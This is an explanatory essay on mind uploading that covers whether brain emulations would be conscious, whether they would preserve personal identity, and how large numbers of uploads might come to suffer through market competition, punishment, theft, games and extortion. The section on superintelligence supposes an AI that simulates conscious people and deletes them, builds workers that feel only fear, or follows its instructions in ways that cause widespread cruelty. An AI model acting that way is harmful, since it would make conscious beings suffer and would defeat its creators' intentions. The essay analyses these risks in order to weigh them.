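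Seth himself holds the more radical view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He thinks life need not be based on carbon. If he is right, even a perfect simulation of a brain would feel nothing, because simulating a metabolism doesn't keep anything alive. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) reports that this position, biological naturalism, has been gaining ground. Seth doesn't claim to have disproved the rival view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. He also thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

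Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that critics must say exactly what structure a simulation lacks. If that structure matters to consciousness, engineers should copy it too. This answers the nitric oxide problem well, but it answers the claim about life less well, because adding detail to a simulation doesn't make it alive. Biological naturalists, however, have yet to explain why a real metabolism should produce feelings when a simulated one can't.

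### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a single whole, beyond anything they do separately. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) sums up the consequence as "being is not doing". Its examples include small circuits that count coins equally well but integrate different amounts of information because they are wired differently. According to the theory, a circuit whose signals never loop back can't be conscious, however intelligently it behaves.

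Tononi and Christof Koch applied the theory to brain emulation in *Consciousness* (2014). They argued that simulating a brain on a computer doesn't produce consciousness, just as simulating a giant star doesn't bend space around the machine. The computer itself has real causes and effects, but each component in a digital circuit connects to only a few others, so they suspected that the machine would amount to many tiny units with almost no integration. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites a worked example in which an ordinary computer simulates a simple integrated system but has a fundamentally different causal structure.

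The star analogy leaves open whether an upload would be conscious. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer is a computer. The dispute is about whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing.

The theory also faces the replacement argument. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) imagines a woman, Mary, with a device replacing the part of her brain responsible for some visual experience. The device works identically but integrates information differently. The theory implies that her experience changes, yet her brain cannot register the change. Defenders of the theory can accept this, since they already hold that an unconscious machine could do anything a conscious one does. But they then have to give up the idea that people generally know what they are experiencing, at least for people with implants.

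The theory allows a silicon machine to be conscious. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another as neurons do. Whether an upload felt anything would then depend on its hardware. On this view, the Fudan University simulation couldn't suffer however accurate it became, because it runs on ordinary graphics processors. A dying person who hoped to survive as an upload would need brain-like chips, and an operator who later moved the upload to an ordinary server would end its experience, even though it would go on saying the same things.

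Expert opinion doesn't settle whether an upload would be conscious. In a March 2026 draft of *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent by 2100. But those researchers are experts on AI, not consciousness. The sceptics Schwitzgebel lists include Seth, Block and Searle. Emulations should be better candidates for consciousness than most AI systems because they copy the brain's organisation, but the objections based on life and integrated information count against both.

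### A future of unconscious uploads

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World* calls the replacement of humans by unconscious uploads the biggest risk of uploading. One forecast is that fast, easily copied uploads will dominate the economy while some biological humans live on their investments. The article calls this too optimistic because uploads that clever should also be able to take the humans' income. Humanity might then die out, leaving a world of active uploads that feel nothing.

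People might also choose this future by mistake. Chalmers expects partial uploading to convince most people that uploads are conscious, because their friends and relatives will behave as they always did after the operation. He is probably right that people would be convinced, but the friends and relatives would behave the same way if the operation had ended their experience. The last doubters might therefore give in without anyone having learned more about whether uploads are conscious.

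How bad that would be depends on what one values. A world without conscious beings contains no suffering, so someone who cares only about preventing suffering would have little to regret. For anyone who values good lives, it would be about as bad as extinction. A society could guard against this outcome by keeping a large population of biological humans, who would need some protected share of the world's wealth.

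### The copy problem

A conscious upload could still be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin with the same organisation and the same kind of experiences as him. If someone shot Chalmers, he wouldn't live on as the twin, so preserving a brain's organisation doesn't guarantee that its owner survives.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On a biological theory, a person survives only as long as their brain or body does, so a destructive scan would kill them. On a psychological theory, a person survives as long as their memories and other mental states continue in the right way, with earlier states helping to cause later ones, so an accurate and conscious upload would probably be the same person.

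Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 percent leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent towards a biological one. The survey included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy from new matter, but none about uploading. Of those who answered the teletransporter question, 38 percent leaned towards saying the traveller survives and 31 percent towards saying the traveller dies.

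His argument for pessimism starts with a harmless scan. Dave wakes up afterwards in his own body, as BioDave, while an upload called DigiDave starts running on a computer. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and friends, and most people would say that he is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. If the scan had killed BioDave, DigiDave would be exactly the same upload, and it is hard to see how BioDave's death could turn DigiDave into Dave. If it couldn't, destructive uploading kills Dave.

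One response is that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave were dead. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else, which many people find unacceptable. The claim that both are Dave is even harder to defend, because they would soon have different thoughts in different places.

Chalmers thinks an optimist's best reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who considered a person whose two brain hemispheres go into separate bodies. Parfit suggested that neither resulting person is identical to the original, but that the original stands in a special relation to both, and that this relation is what matters in survival. Dave could survive in this sense as both BioDave and DigiDave.

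On Parfit's view, Dave survives as each of his copies. If a thousand copies were stolen and tormented, Dave himself would face that torment, whereas on the pessimistic view it would happen to a thousand other people. So the more confident a dying person is of surviving as an upload, the more reason they have to fear for themselves what its holder might do.

### Survival by small steps

Chalmers argues that a person could survive uploading by imagining that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with silicon each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one operation would kill him. If one did, the surgeons could repeat the process with smaller pieces until the loss of a single neuron was fatal, but people survive losing neurons all the time. If Dave survives every step, he is still the same person at the end.

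The surgeons could then work faster. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, especially if he stays awake and his stream of experience is unbroken. Minutes or seconds seem no different in principle. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

A pessimist can reply that a person survives because of the intermediate stages. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks one by one, most people call the result the same ship, but they wouldn't say that of a duplicate built from scratch. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best answer, but he cautions that the question about the ship may be only about words, while the question about Dave seems to be whether he lives or dies.

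Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and would happily choose it over life in a failing body. But destructive uploading may well come first, and people would have less reason to expect to survive it.

The same problem affects people who have their brains preserved at death. If doctors could repair and restart a preserved brain, Chalmers thinks its owner would be like a patient waking from a long coma. An upload made from the brain would raise the same doubts about consciousness and identity as any other upload. A donor who takes the pessimistic view of uploading might therefore leave instructions to wait until the brain itself can be revived.

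### Agar's wager

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) argues that people can decide whether to upload without settling the philosophical questions. He treats the decision as a bet on whether uploads would think and feel, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects, or do neither, as the philosopher John Searle expects.

| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to upload | You live, with the improvements a biological brain allows | You live, with the same improvements |
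| Upload and destroy your brain | You live much longer, with far greater powers | You die, and an unconscious machine replaces you |

Agar thinks that someone who is 80 percent sure of Kurzweil's view should still refuse to upload. He considers a 20 percent chance of death too high, and asking earlier uploads how they felt wouldn't reduce it, because they would claim to be conscious whether or not they were. He compares an unlucky patient to a person with Alzheimer's disease who never discovers how much they have lost because an electronic assistant supplies every forgotten name. The wager is about consciousness, but doubt about identity strengthens it, because the patient would also die if the upload were conscious but a different person.

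If all years counted equally, an 80 percent chance of 10,000 years would be worth 8,000, far more than a certain 1,000, so the odds alone don't make refusal rational. Agar answers that each extra benefit matters less to the person choosing. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars to a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100 million, although the average winnings are the same. He thinks a long, healthy biological life would satisfy most of people's desires, and that few of those desires require a vastly enhanced mind.

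He also assumes that this biological life will be available. He expects that before anyone can upload a human, medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. He acknowledges that this is a guess and accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with terminal cancer if it came first.

This exception covers much of the case for building the technology, because the people uploading is supposed to save are dying. The wager gives them almost no reason to refuse, although it gives healthy people a good one. Someone with six months to live who is 80 percent sure of surviving the upload needs to expect only seven and a half months as an upload to break even. At 1 percent, they would need 50 years. If the scan takes place after death, they give up only the money it costs.

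But Agar considers only whether a person survives uploading. A dying person also has to consider surviving under somebody cruel or careless, so they most need to know who would control the computer. The earlier break-even calculation for happy and miserable lives also works for one person's future. If good and bad outcomes would last equally long, and a year of torment is as bad as ten happy years are good, someone who cares only about their own future should accept a scan after death if the chance of torment, given that they survive, is below about 9 percent. The chance of surviving doesn't change that limit, because it multiplies the good and bad years equally.

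## Whether large numbers of uploads would be made to suffer

Whoever controls an upload's computer would largely decide how its life goes. An owner might want the upload's labour, a government might want to punish it, and a thief might want to hurt it. An artificial intelligence might run it for a purpose that has nothing to do with its feelings. Laboratories might also cause suffering while they are still learning to build emulations.

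No uploads exist, so nobody has measured how likely any of these outcomes is, and the arguments rest on economics, history and psychology. Sotala and Gloor think suffering risks have a reasonable probability, but they don't estimate the probability of any specific way one might come about.

### Competition for work

Mass suffering could occur without anyone being cruel. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes an economy run by uploads, which he calls ems. In this economy, a firm trains one em to do a job, then copies it a million times.

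Copying would push the price of uploads' work down toward the cost of running them. Suppose, for illustration, that clients pay $50,000 a year for an accountant's work and that an upload can do it for $1,000 in hardware and electricity. The first owner clears $49,000 a year and can double that by copying a file. Rival owners do the same, accountants become plentiful, and the price of their work falls. Owners stop adding copies only when the price gets close to $1,000, because below that each copy loses money. Economists call this a Malthusian state, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations grow until most people earn just enough to stay alive. Uploads could reach that point as fast as factories could supply the computers.

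At such low wages, small differences in productivity determine which workers exist. Suppose a contented accountant finishes 100 tax returns for every $1,000 of running costs, and an anxious version of the same mind finishes 102. Competition pushes the price of a return down to about $9.80, which is what it costs the anxious version to do one. The contented version now earns $980 and costs $1,000, so its owner replaces it, even though nobody wants accountants to be anxious. If the contented version finished 102 returns instead, the same process would fill the economy with contented accountants.

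In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2017) warns against guessing how uploaded workers would feel by imagining ourselves in their place. An owner could easily adjust an upload's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery, and an owner who wanted the highest return would choose whichever mood was most productive.

Most people are fairly happy now, but uploads might not be. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the balance of good and bad feelings they report is about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Evolution shaped those moods in hunter-gatherers on the African savanna, and they may not suit edited minds in virtual offices. Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have spread because it advertised good health and good standing to the rest of the group. If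 so, people may be happier than their work requires, and an owner of uploads who cared only about output would turn the cheerfulness down.

In his pessimistic version, joyful workers waste effort on flights of fancy, while sullen or anxious ones concentrate on avoiding mistakes. He pictures an exhausted worker on a steep treadmill, whose next break is 49 years away and will also be its death. He claims only that nobody knows it won't be like this. He also describes an optimistic version, in which uploads need not fall ill, virtual palaces and beaches are cheap, and the upload economy could be close to paradise if joyful eagerness makes minds productive.

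Hanson expects uploads to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy, according to Sotala and Gloor's summary of his book. A commenter whom another reader greets as Robin, apparently Hanson, defends this view under *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's post about the same part of Bostrom's book. The commenter argues that having a low wage is nothing like being a slave, since most people in history were poor and few of them lived as slaves do. Poor uploads would work long hours, but they would feel no hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted to, and their surroundings would look luxurious to us.

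Someone objected that uploads who cared about luxury would lose their jobs to uploads who thought only about work. The reply was that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. That is true, but luxurious surroundings don't stop a worker from being anxious.

Hanson also asks people not to reject these descendants too quickly. In a passage that the reading group quotes, he compares doing so to disowning a child without first studying the child's life. Foragers despised how farmers lived, and farmers despised how industrial workers lived, yet we would advise both to look at the new life from the inside before condemning it. This is good advice about farmers, because nobody had edited them to enjoy farming, but an upload's praise for its own life is much weaker evidence that the life is good if its owner chose it from thousands of candidates for liking the job.

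Sotala and Gloor object that Hanson's result depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being, and that he gives no reason to expect happy uploads if it doesn't. They seem to be right, though Bostrom's gloomy version depends just as much on misery happening to go with productivity. The economist Bryan Caplan criticized Hanson's book more harshly on Econlib (2016). Even assuming the technology works, he found the reasoning not very rigorous, and he complained that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind.

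Studies of human workers slightly support Hanson's view. IZA World of Labor's *Are happy workers more productive?* reports a large correlation between long-term happiness and productivity, and a positive one between job satisfaction and productivity. The results for workers' emotions are mixed and depend on how researchers measured them. Emotions matter most here, because a person can be satisfied with a job that makes them anxious all day. The review also links happiness to creativity, which helps an inventor but may not help an owner who wants accurate tax returns. No study has tested the moods that an owner could create by editing a mind.

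Owners might not need their uploads to suffer. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", guided by more and less pleasant feelings without ever suffering. If such minds worked as well as others, an owner would lose nothing by using them. In an article on Reducing Suffering about why animals feel both pleasure and pain, the author admits to being very confused about whether this is possible, and doubts that our "robot descendants" would build such minds out of kindness anyway.

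Asking for consent would protect uploads less than it protects human workers, because an owner who needs a million workers has to persuade only one person, who can then be copied. One participant in the reading group pointed out that some people already care so little about what happens to a copy of themselves that they would agree to copying with almost no assurances. Their copies would make up the workforce. The participant also thought that some people facing starvation would accept experiments on their own minds in return for a promise not to be left in abject pain.

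### What could stop a race to misery

A minimum standard could stop the anxious accountant from undercutting the contented one. If misery raised output by only 2 percent, as in the example, requiring contentment would reduce those workers' output by only about 2 percent. The rule would have to apply everywhere, because otherwise an owner in a country without it could take the business. Sotala and Gloor compare such problems to disarmament. Nearly everyone would gain if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has a reason to go first. Owners would be more tempted to break the rule if misery raised output by more than 2 percent.

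As a different remedy, the reading group discussed treating a person and all their copies as one "citizen unit" with a fixed vote and a guaranteed income. Units that made too many copies would then impoverish only themselves. But a unit allowed to decide which of its members live could threaten and abuse them. The law could let abused members leave with an income of their own, but then population growth would start again. The crowded units would also contain most of the minds. Suppose 99 units have ten members each and one has a million, and each unit receives the same income. More than 99.9 percent of uploads would live in the poor unit, even though the other 99 were comfortable.

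Bostrom favours keeping somebody in a position to intervene if things go badly, and giving uploads a way to end their existence if their lives become worse than not existing. He thinks competition might eventually replace uploads with machines that are less like brains and feel neither pain nor pleasure.

### Punishment

Governments might make uploads suffer on purpose. Sotala and Gloor note that many people still want criminals to suffer severely, and that some of the gladiators who entertained Roman crowds were convicts. A government that could scan a condemned prisoner could execute the prisoner and then keep punishing the upload. Legislators might present this as mercy, since the prisoner would in some sense still be alive.

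Long prison sentences would be cheap. If computers became as efficient as the brain, the electricity for a thousand subjective years would cost about $26,000. A million prisoners serving such sentences would live a billion subjective years, about 0.06 percent of the years that humans have lived so far. That would be an appalling crime, but far too small to count as a suffering risk. The total would be much larger if the sentences never ended and the government ran the prisoners faster. At a thousand times normal speed, the same million prisoners would live a billion subjective years every calendar year, and after about 1,700 years they would have lived as many years as all humans so far.

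Punishment is easier to prevent than secret cruelty because punishment deters people only if they know about it. Voters and courts would therefore hear of it, and courts could limit sentences in subjective years as well as calendar years. These safeguards work only where voters and courts have power. A dictatorship could punish whomever it liked, and a dictator who was also an upload might never die.

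### Stolen copies

Today, a sadist who wants to torture someone has to find a victim, keep them alive and avoid the police. A stolen upload would make all of this easier, because it would have no body to keep alive and its family might never know the copy existed.

One reader of *The Age of Em* turned this into a general argument in an online discussion. The reader argued that a mind in software can be copied, and therefore stolen, and that some sadists have power. Given enough time, a sadist will almost certainly get hold of a copy of any given upload, and nothing guarantees that the copy will ever be free again. The reader concluded that the kindest course was to destroy people's brains before anyone could upload them, and asked others to refute this. One replied that nobody is in a position to decide for other people which risks they take.

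When asked for estimates, the reader assumed that 1 percent of people are psychopaths, that a person has a 1 percent chance each year of suffering a violent crime, and that 10 billion people could be uploaded. The reader also assumed that a mind would run on 20 watts and that the 900 kilowatt-hours an American household uses each month could run it for a century. That much electricity would actually run it for only about five years. Even so, a household could keep about 60 uploaded captives running continuously on the power it uses now. If all 100 million psychopaths did this, they would hold about 6 billion captives. But psychopathy is not the same as sadism, and most people with either trait would presumably not use their electricity this way. If one psychopath in 10,000 did, there would be about 600,000 captives.

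Hanson replied that torture isn't usually profitable, so most of what uploads experienced would not be torture. Even if some rich people were cruel and could afford a lot of it, he argued, it would be a small fraction of the whole. He added that anyone who worries about the total amount of torture, rather than its share, should worry about any future that grows, and should want civilisation to end. The reader answered that other people's happiness would be little comfort to a captive.

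They were arguing about different quantities, which need not rise and fall together. The table uses invented numbers to show the difference. The share of uploads in captivity is roughly the yearly chance of capture multiplied by the average number of years a captive is held. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of capture at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Uploads alive | Share held captive | Captives at any time | Average captivity | One upload's chance of capture in 100,000 years |
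|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | one in a million | 1 million | 1 year | about 10% |
| 1 trillion | one in a million | 1 million | 1,000 years | 0.01% |
| 1,000 trillion | one in a million | 1 billion | 1,000 years | 0.01% |

Torture makes up a millionth of all experience in every row, so Hanson's reply applies to all of them. But the third row has a thousand times as many captives as the others, and an upload in the first row has about a one in ten chance of being a captive at some point. So people cannot infer the number of victims or their own risk from the small share of experience that is torture.

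The reader's conclusion that capture is nearly certain depends on the yearly risk never falling. At a constant 1 percent, the chance of capture would be 63 percent after one century and over 99 percent after five. However, the 1 percent estimate was for all violent crime, and kidnapping followed by endless torture is far rarer. Security could also improve. If the risk were one in 10,000 a year during the first century and halved every century after that, an upload's total risk would stay below 2 percent however long it lived.

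In a related discussion, someone pointed out that the same argument would count against making biological people immortal, since they too might be kidnapped if they lived long enough. Capture and enslavement were once a real danger in many places, but large parts of the world have almost eliminated that danger. The same person asked why captives wouldn't eventually escape if everything possible happens eventually. Perhaps they would, but they might suffer for a million years first.

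Copying makes the problem worse for anyone who sells their mind to many employers. If a million copies of one worker each had a one-in-a-million chance of capture, the chance that a thief would take at least one would be 63 percent. A worker who expected to survive as every copy would have good reason to refuse to sell them. Designers might try to give each upload control over its own feelings, so that a captor could delete it but not hurt it. That would work only as long as the captor couldn't find and remove the controls.

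### People simulated by a superintelligence

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might create conscious people without caring whether they suffered. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". To learn how humans behave, an AI might simulate some in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them through many situations, and delete them once it had its results. It might also simulate the history of life on Earth, perhaps to estimate how likely it was to meet other civilisations, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals. Sotala and Gloor warn that, with enough computers, simulated minds could outnumber all others.

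Such an AI might also build workers that feel pain, if pain were the most efficient way to control them. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that bad and good feelings serve different purposes. Fear makes an animal flee and disgust makes it back away, while joy leads it to play, which helps it gain skills and friends. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have little use for ones that developed their own strengths, so it might include the fear and leave out the joy. A human owner who edited uploads could reason the same way.

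Even an AI with good intentions could cause suffering. One that put great value on future happy lives might use machines that suffer to settle space, because designing painless ones would take longer and the delay would prevent too many of those lives. An AI that learned its values from history might pick up bad ones. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought the improper dreams it might give women were worse than the pain.

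Or an AI might follow its instructions too generously. Sotala and Gloor imagine its creators telling it to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, which they think would practically guarantee widespread cruelty. If a single star can support 10<sup>25</sup> minds and a sadist filled one star's worth of computers with victims, it would take far less than a second for the victims' combined years of suffering to equal all the years humans have lived so far. The victims would still be a tiny fraction of everyone in a civilisation that spanned billions of stars.

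A ban on uploading would do little to prevent any of this, because a superintelligence could probably design people without scanning anyone. Stored scans would save it some work and let it simulate particular individuals. Safer AI would help much more. Sotala and Gloor think it is easier to give an AI goals that merely avoid a terrible future than to teach it everything people value. They suggest research into a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails. They also cite a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky never to give an AI a complete description of human values, because a small error could reverse its goal and make it pursue whatever people most want to avoid. But an AI that did share human values might be the best protection for uploads, since it could find and stop captors whom human inspectors would miss.

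### Suffering as a threat

Someone might also create suffering minds, or threaten to, in order to extort people who care about them. Cruelty would then be profitable, which is an exception to Hanson's claim that torture usually isn't.

Suppose an extortionist always carries out threats that fail, gains 100 units of wealth when a threat succeeds, and spends 5 when one fails. The threat is worth making if the chance that the target gives in is above about 4.8 percent, since 0.048 × 100 is slightly more than 0.952 × 5. Torturing uploads might cost very little, so even people who rarely gave in could attract threats. An extortionist whose threat succeeds has no further need to hurt anyone, so the suffering comes from threats that fail and from any victims the extortionist torments beforehand to prove that the threat is serious.

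People could deter extortionists by committing never to give in and convincing others that they meant it, because an extortionist who knew they would not give in would gain nothing from the threat. But it would be hard to keep that commitment while somebody tortured a million people, and an extortionist may not believe in advance that anyone could. The problem would also affect AI systems designed to be kind. Sotala and Gloor warn that if one of several superintelligences had reducing suffering as its fallback goal, the others could create suffering to control it.

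### Factory farming and laziness

History shows that a rich society can inflict suffering on a huge scale without wanting to. Sotala and Gloor's main example is factory farming, in which producers keep animals in whatever conditions maximise output. They also point to the transatlantic slave trade. Advances in seafaring made it possible, and it sent close to 12 million Africans across the ocean.

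The writer Ben West draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same history. He argues in an essay that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They buy meat from factory farms because it is cheap, and they would buy meat grown from cells if that became cheaper. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour. So as technology improves, the desire for efficiency could end suffering that appeals to conscience did not. West grants that this doesn't rule out massive suffering in the future.

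How far the farming comparison applies to uploads depends on what their comfort would cost. A farmer who gives each hen more room has to pay for land, while an owner who gives an upload a garden pays only for a little extra computing, so laziness would do less harm to uploads than it does to hens. But an owner who found that anxious uploads worked harder would have to give up income to make them content, as the farmer does. Unlike hens, uploads could complain, but slaves could too, and the slave trade still lasted for centuries.

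Computer games could make large numbers of uploads suffer if designers used them as characters. Players already kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents in a single game. Sotala and Gloor note that if those opponents were conscious, a popular game could have far more victims than players. With a hundred million players and a thousand opponents each, 100 billion conscious beings would live short and violent lives. A designer who only wanted to give players something to shoot wouldn't emulate a human brain, because a much simpler program can be a convincing target. But a designer might use uploads if players wanted realistic characters and copying an upload were the cheapest way to supply them.

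### Whether a little kindness would be enough

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) makes a more ambitious argument for optimism. He imagines hedonium, computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and dolorium, its equivalent for pain. A civilisation that settled the galaxy and devoted even a modest part of its resources to either would produce so much pleasure or pain that everything else, including life on Earth, would hardly affect the total.

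The balance would then be

net pleasure = energy spent on hedonium × *H* − energy spent on dolorium × *D*

where *H* and *D* are the amounts of pleasure and pain that each produces per unit of energy. Shulman's default assumption is that *H* equals *D*, since intense pleasure and intense pain seem to place similar demands on memory, reflection and decision-making. If they are equal, pleasure wins whenever hedonium gets more energy. Hardly anyone wants pain for its own sake, so he thinks even quite weak benevolence could be enough, as could a few pleasure-seekers who turned themselves into hedonium.

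Human experience suggests that pain is stronger than pleasure. Shulman's explanation is that an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains by mating once, so evolution made deadly injury more painful than sex is pleasurable. Designers of artificial minds would not have to copy that imbalance. Gwern, a commenter, replied that painful states may be easier to produce because far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating a few nerves is enough to cause horrific pain. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to damage because damage is easy to detect, and that artificial minds need not have this link either.

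Knutsson (2017) doubts that the claim means anything definite. He points out that nobody could say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without knowing what counts as one unit of each, and Shulman's units of pleasure and pain have the same problem. Philosophers have proposed using the smallest difference a person can notice, but it is unclear what that would mean for a machine built to maximise such differences. Knutsson also notes that Shulman leaves out the cost of developing the hardware, and pain-producing hardware might be cheaper or easier to create. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that, on some Epicurean views, the complete absence of pain is the greatest possible pleasure, so no engineering could produce a pleasure as great as the worst pain is bad. Until someone can define the units, it seems wiser to treat *H* = *D* as a guess.

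Astronomical suffering could occur even without a net suffering outcome. Suppose a civilisation spends 3 percent of a galaxy's energy on hedonium and 1 percent on dolorium. If *H* equals *D*, it produces three times as much pleasure as pain, and a net suffering outcome is unlikely. If dolorium were three times as efficient, pleasure and pain would be equal. In both cases, the dolorium would produce astronomical suffering. Sotala and Gloor accept that Shulman's reasoning makes a net suffering outcome less likely, but think the possibility of such hardware makes astronomical suffering more likely, partly because extortionists could use it. One of Shulman's commenters thought the two kinds of hardware would tend to appear together, since a rival could extort resources from people who cared about pleasure by threatening to produce pain.

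The same commenter expected competition to keep both rare, because civilisations that used their energy for growth would overtake those that used it to produce feeling. Uploads whose wages barely covered their running costs would have nothing left to spend on making anyone happy. The owners of the hardware might have plenty, so Shulman's argument depends mostly on how kind those owners would be.

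## What blocking or delaying uploading would change

If uploading were banned, those owners could still use their computers to run artificial intelligences, some of which might suffer too. We should therefore estimate how much suffering a ban prevents by comparing a world with uploads to the world that would exist without them, which may also contain plenty of digital suffering.

If uploading is banned, employers will use AI workers instead of uploaded ones, but that won't help a dying person who wanted a scan. Suppose a ban removes 100 uploaded workers, each with an 80 percent chance of being conscious, and 100 AI workers replace them. If each AI has a 20 percent chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious workers falls from 80 to 20. If each has an 80 percent chance, the number stays at 80, and their suffering may be harder to recognise because they aren't built like brains.

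Some harms are possible only with uploading. If a person has never been scanned, a government can't keep punishing them after they die, and a thief can't torment a copy of them. An effective ban on uploading would protect everyone now alive from both harms.

### Which digital minds are likely to come first

The most direct evidence about the order of arrival is *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey by Caviola and Saad (2025). In February and March 2025 they questioned 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no particular expertise. Caviola and Saad counted a computer system as a digital mind only if it could have experiences and could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

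The respondents' median estimates were a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible and a 73 percent chance that somebody will eventually create one. Their median estimates for when somebody will have done so were 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. The table shows how the respondents compared different kinds of system. Its figures are medians, so the last column doesn't add up to 100.

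| Kind of system | Chance that it could have experiences in principle | Chance that it will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning, such as a language model | 70% | 50% |
| Other designs | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind ever exists | – | 20% |

Brain simulations did best in the first column because they copy something that already has experiences, but they did badly in the second because machine learning is attracting heavy investment while large brain simulation projects have disappointed. One respondent mentioned the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and fell short of its ambitious goals. If a digital mind is ever created, the estimated chance that the first one will be a brain simulation is only about one in five.

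Respondents also expected fast growth. Asked to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, they gave a median estimate that digital minds would match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years, and of a trillion within ten. A few expected far slower growth, which raised the averages to 89 and 498 years, even excluding those who answered "never". If the medians are right and the first such mind appears in 2040, digital minds could have the welfare capacity of a trillion humans by 2050, about when Schons hopes for the first human emulation.

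The respondents were mildly hopeful about how those minds would fare, with a median answer of 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), though a fifth expected more bad than good. Some thought designers would build in contentment, or that happier systems would sell better. Others feared training might be painful, and that users who don't believe software can feel would mistreat it. The question rested on the same assumption about machine learning, so the answers are not a forecast of how uploads would live.

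Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Most respondents reported some connection to effective altruism, the LessWrong forum or AI safety. The dates therefore deserve little trust, but the ranking of machine learning ahead of brain simulation is more reliable because anyone can check where funding is going.

Events since the survey fit that ranking. The median respondent gave only a 27.5 percent chance that digital minds would arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Caviola and Saad report that the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October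 2032, about 15 years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. The forecast could move again, but emulation is far behind. Its landmarks in 2026 were a map of a male fly's nervous system and Eon's simulated fly.

Rapid progress in AI doesn't show that AI feels anything. Some respondents took today's models as evidence that a system can be capable without being conscious. If capable AI never feels, uploads might be the only digital minds that suffer, and banning them could remove most of the danger. A ban on uploads therefore makes most sense to someone who thinks software can feel only if it copies a brain. Anyone who expects language models or their successors to feel should worry more about them than about uploads.

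AI might also make uploading possible sooner. It already does much of the neuron tracing, and some respondents expected it to speed up emulation further. A sufficiently capable AI might solve the remaining problems itself, in which case a ban would have to restrain the AI as well as the neuroscientists.

### Whether uploads would make AI safer or more dangerous

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If a company could afford to run 1,000 uploads on the day the first one works, and the price of computing halved every two years, a ten-year delay would let it start with 32,000 for the same money. Lawmakers would have less time to react, and a careless owner could hurt 32 times as many people before anyone noticed.

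Since the Fudan University simulation, though, lack of data has looked like a bigger obstacle than lack of computing power. Uploading may therefore arrive more suddenly than Eckersley and Sandberg hoped even if nobody delays it, but delay would make its arrival more sudden still.

They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. A larger group would presumably make it harder for any one upload or owner to dominate. But if the first emulations were damaged, there would also be more victims.

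Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time from thieves, but more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if that time is easily stolen. Openness makes emulation safer when computers are secure and may make it more dangerous when they aren't. They lean towards the more secure scenario and tentatively recommend open research and free software. This will trouble anyone worried about stolen uploads, because free emulation software would work just as well for a captor.

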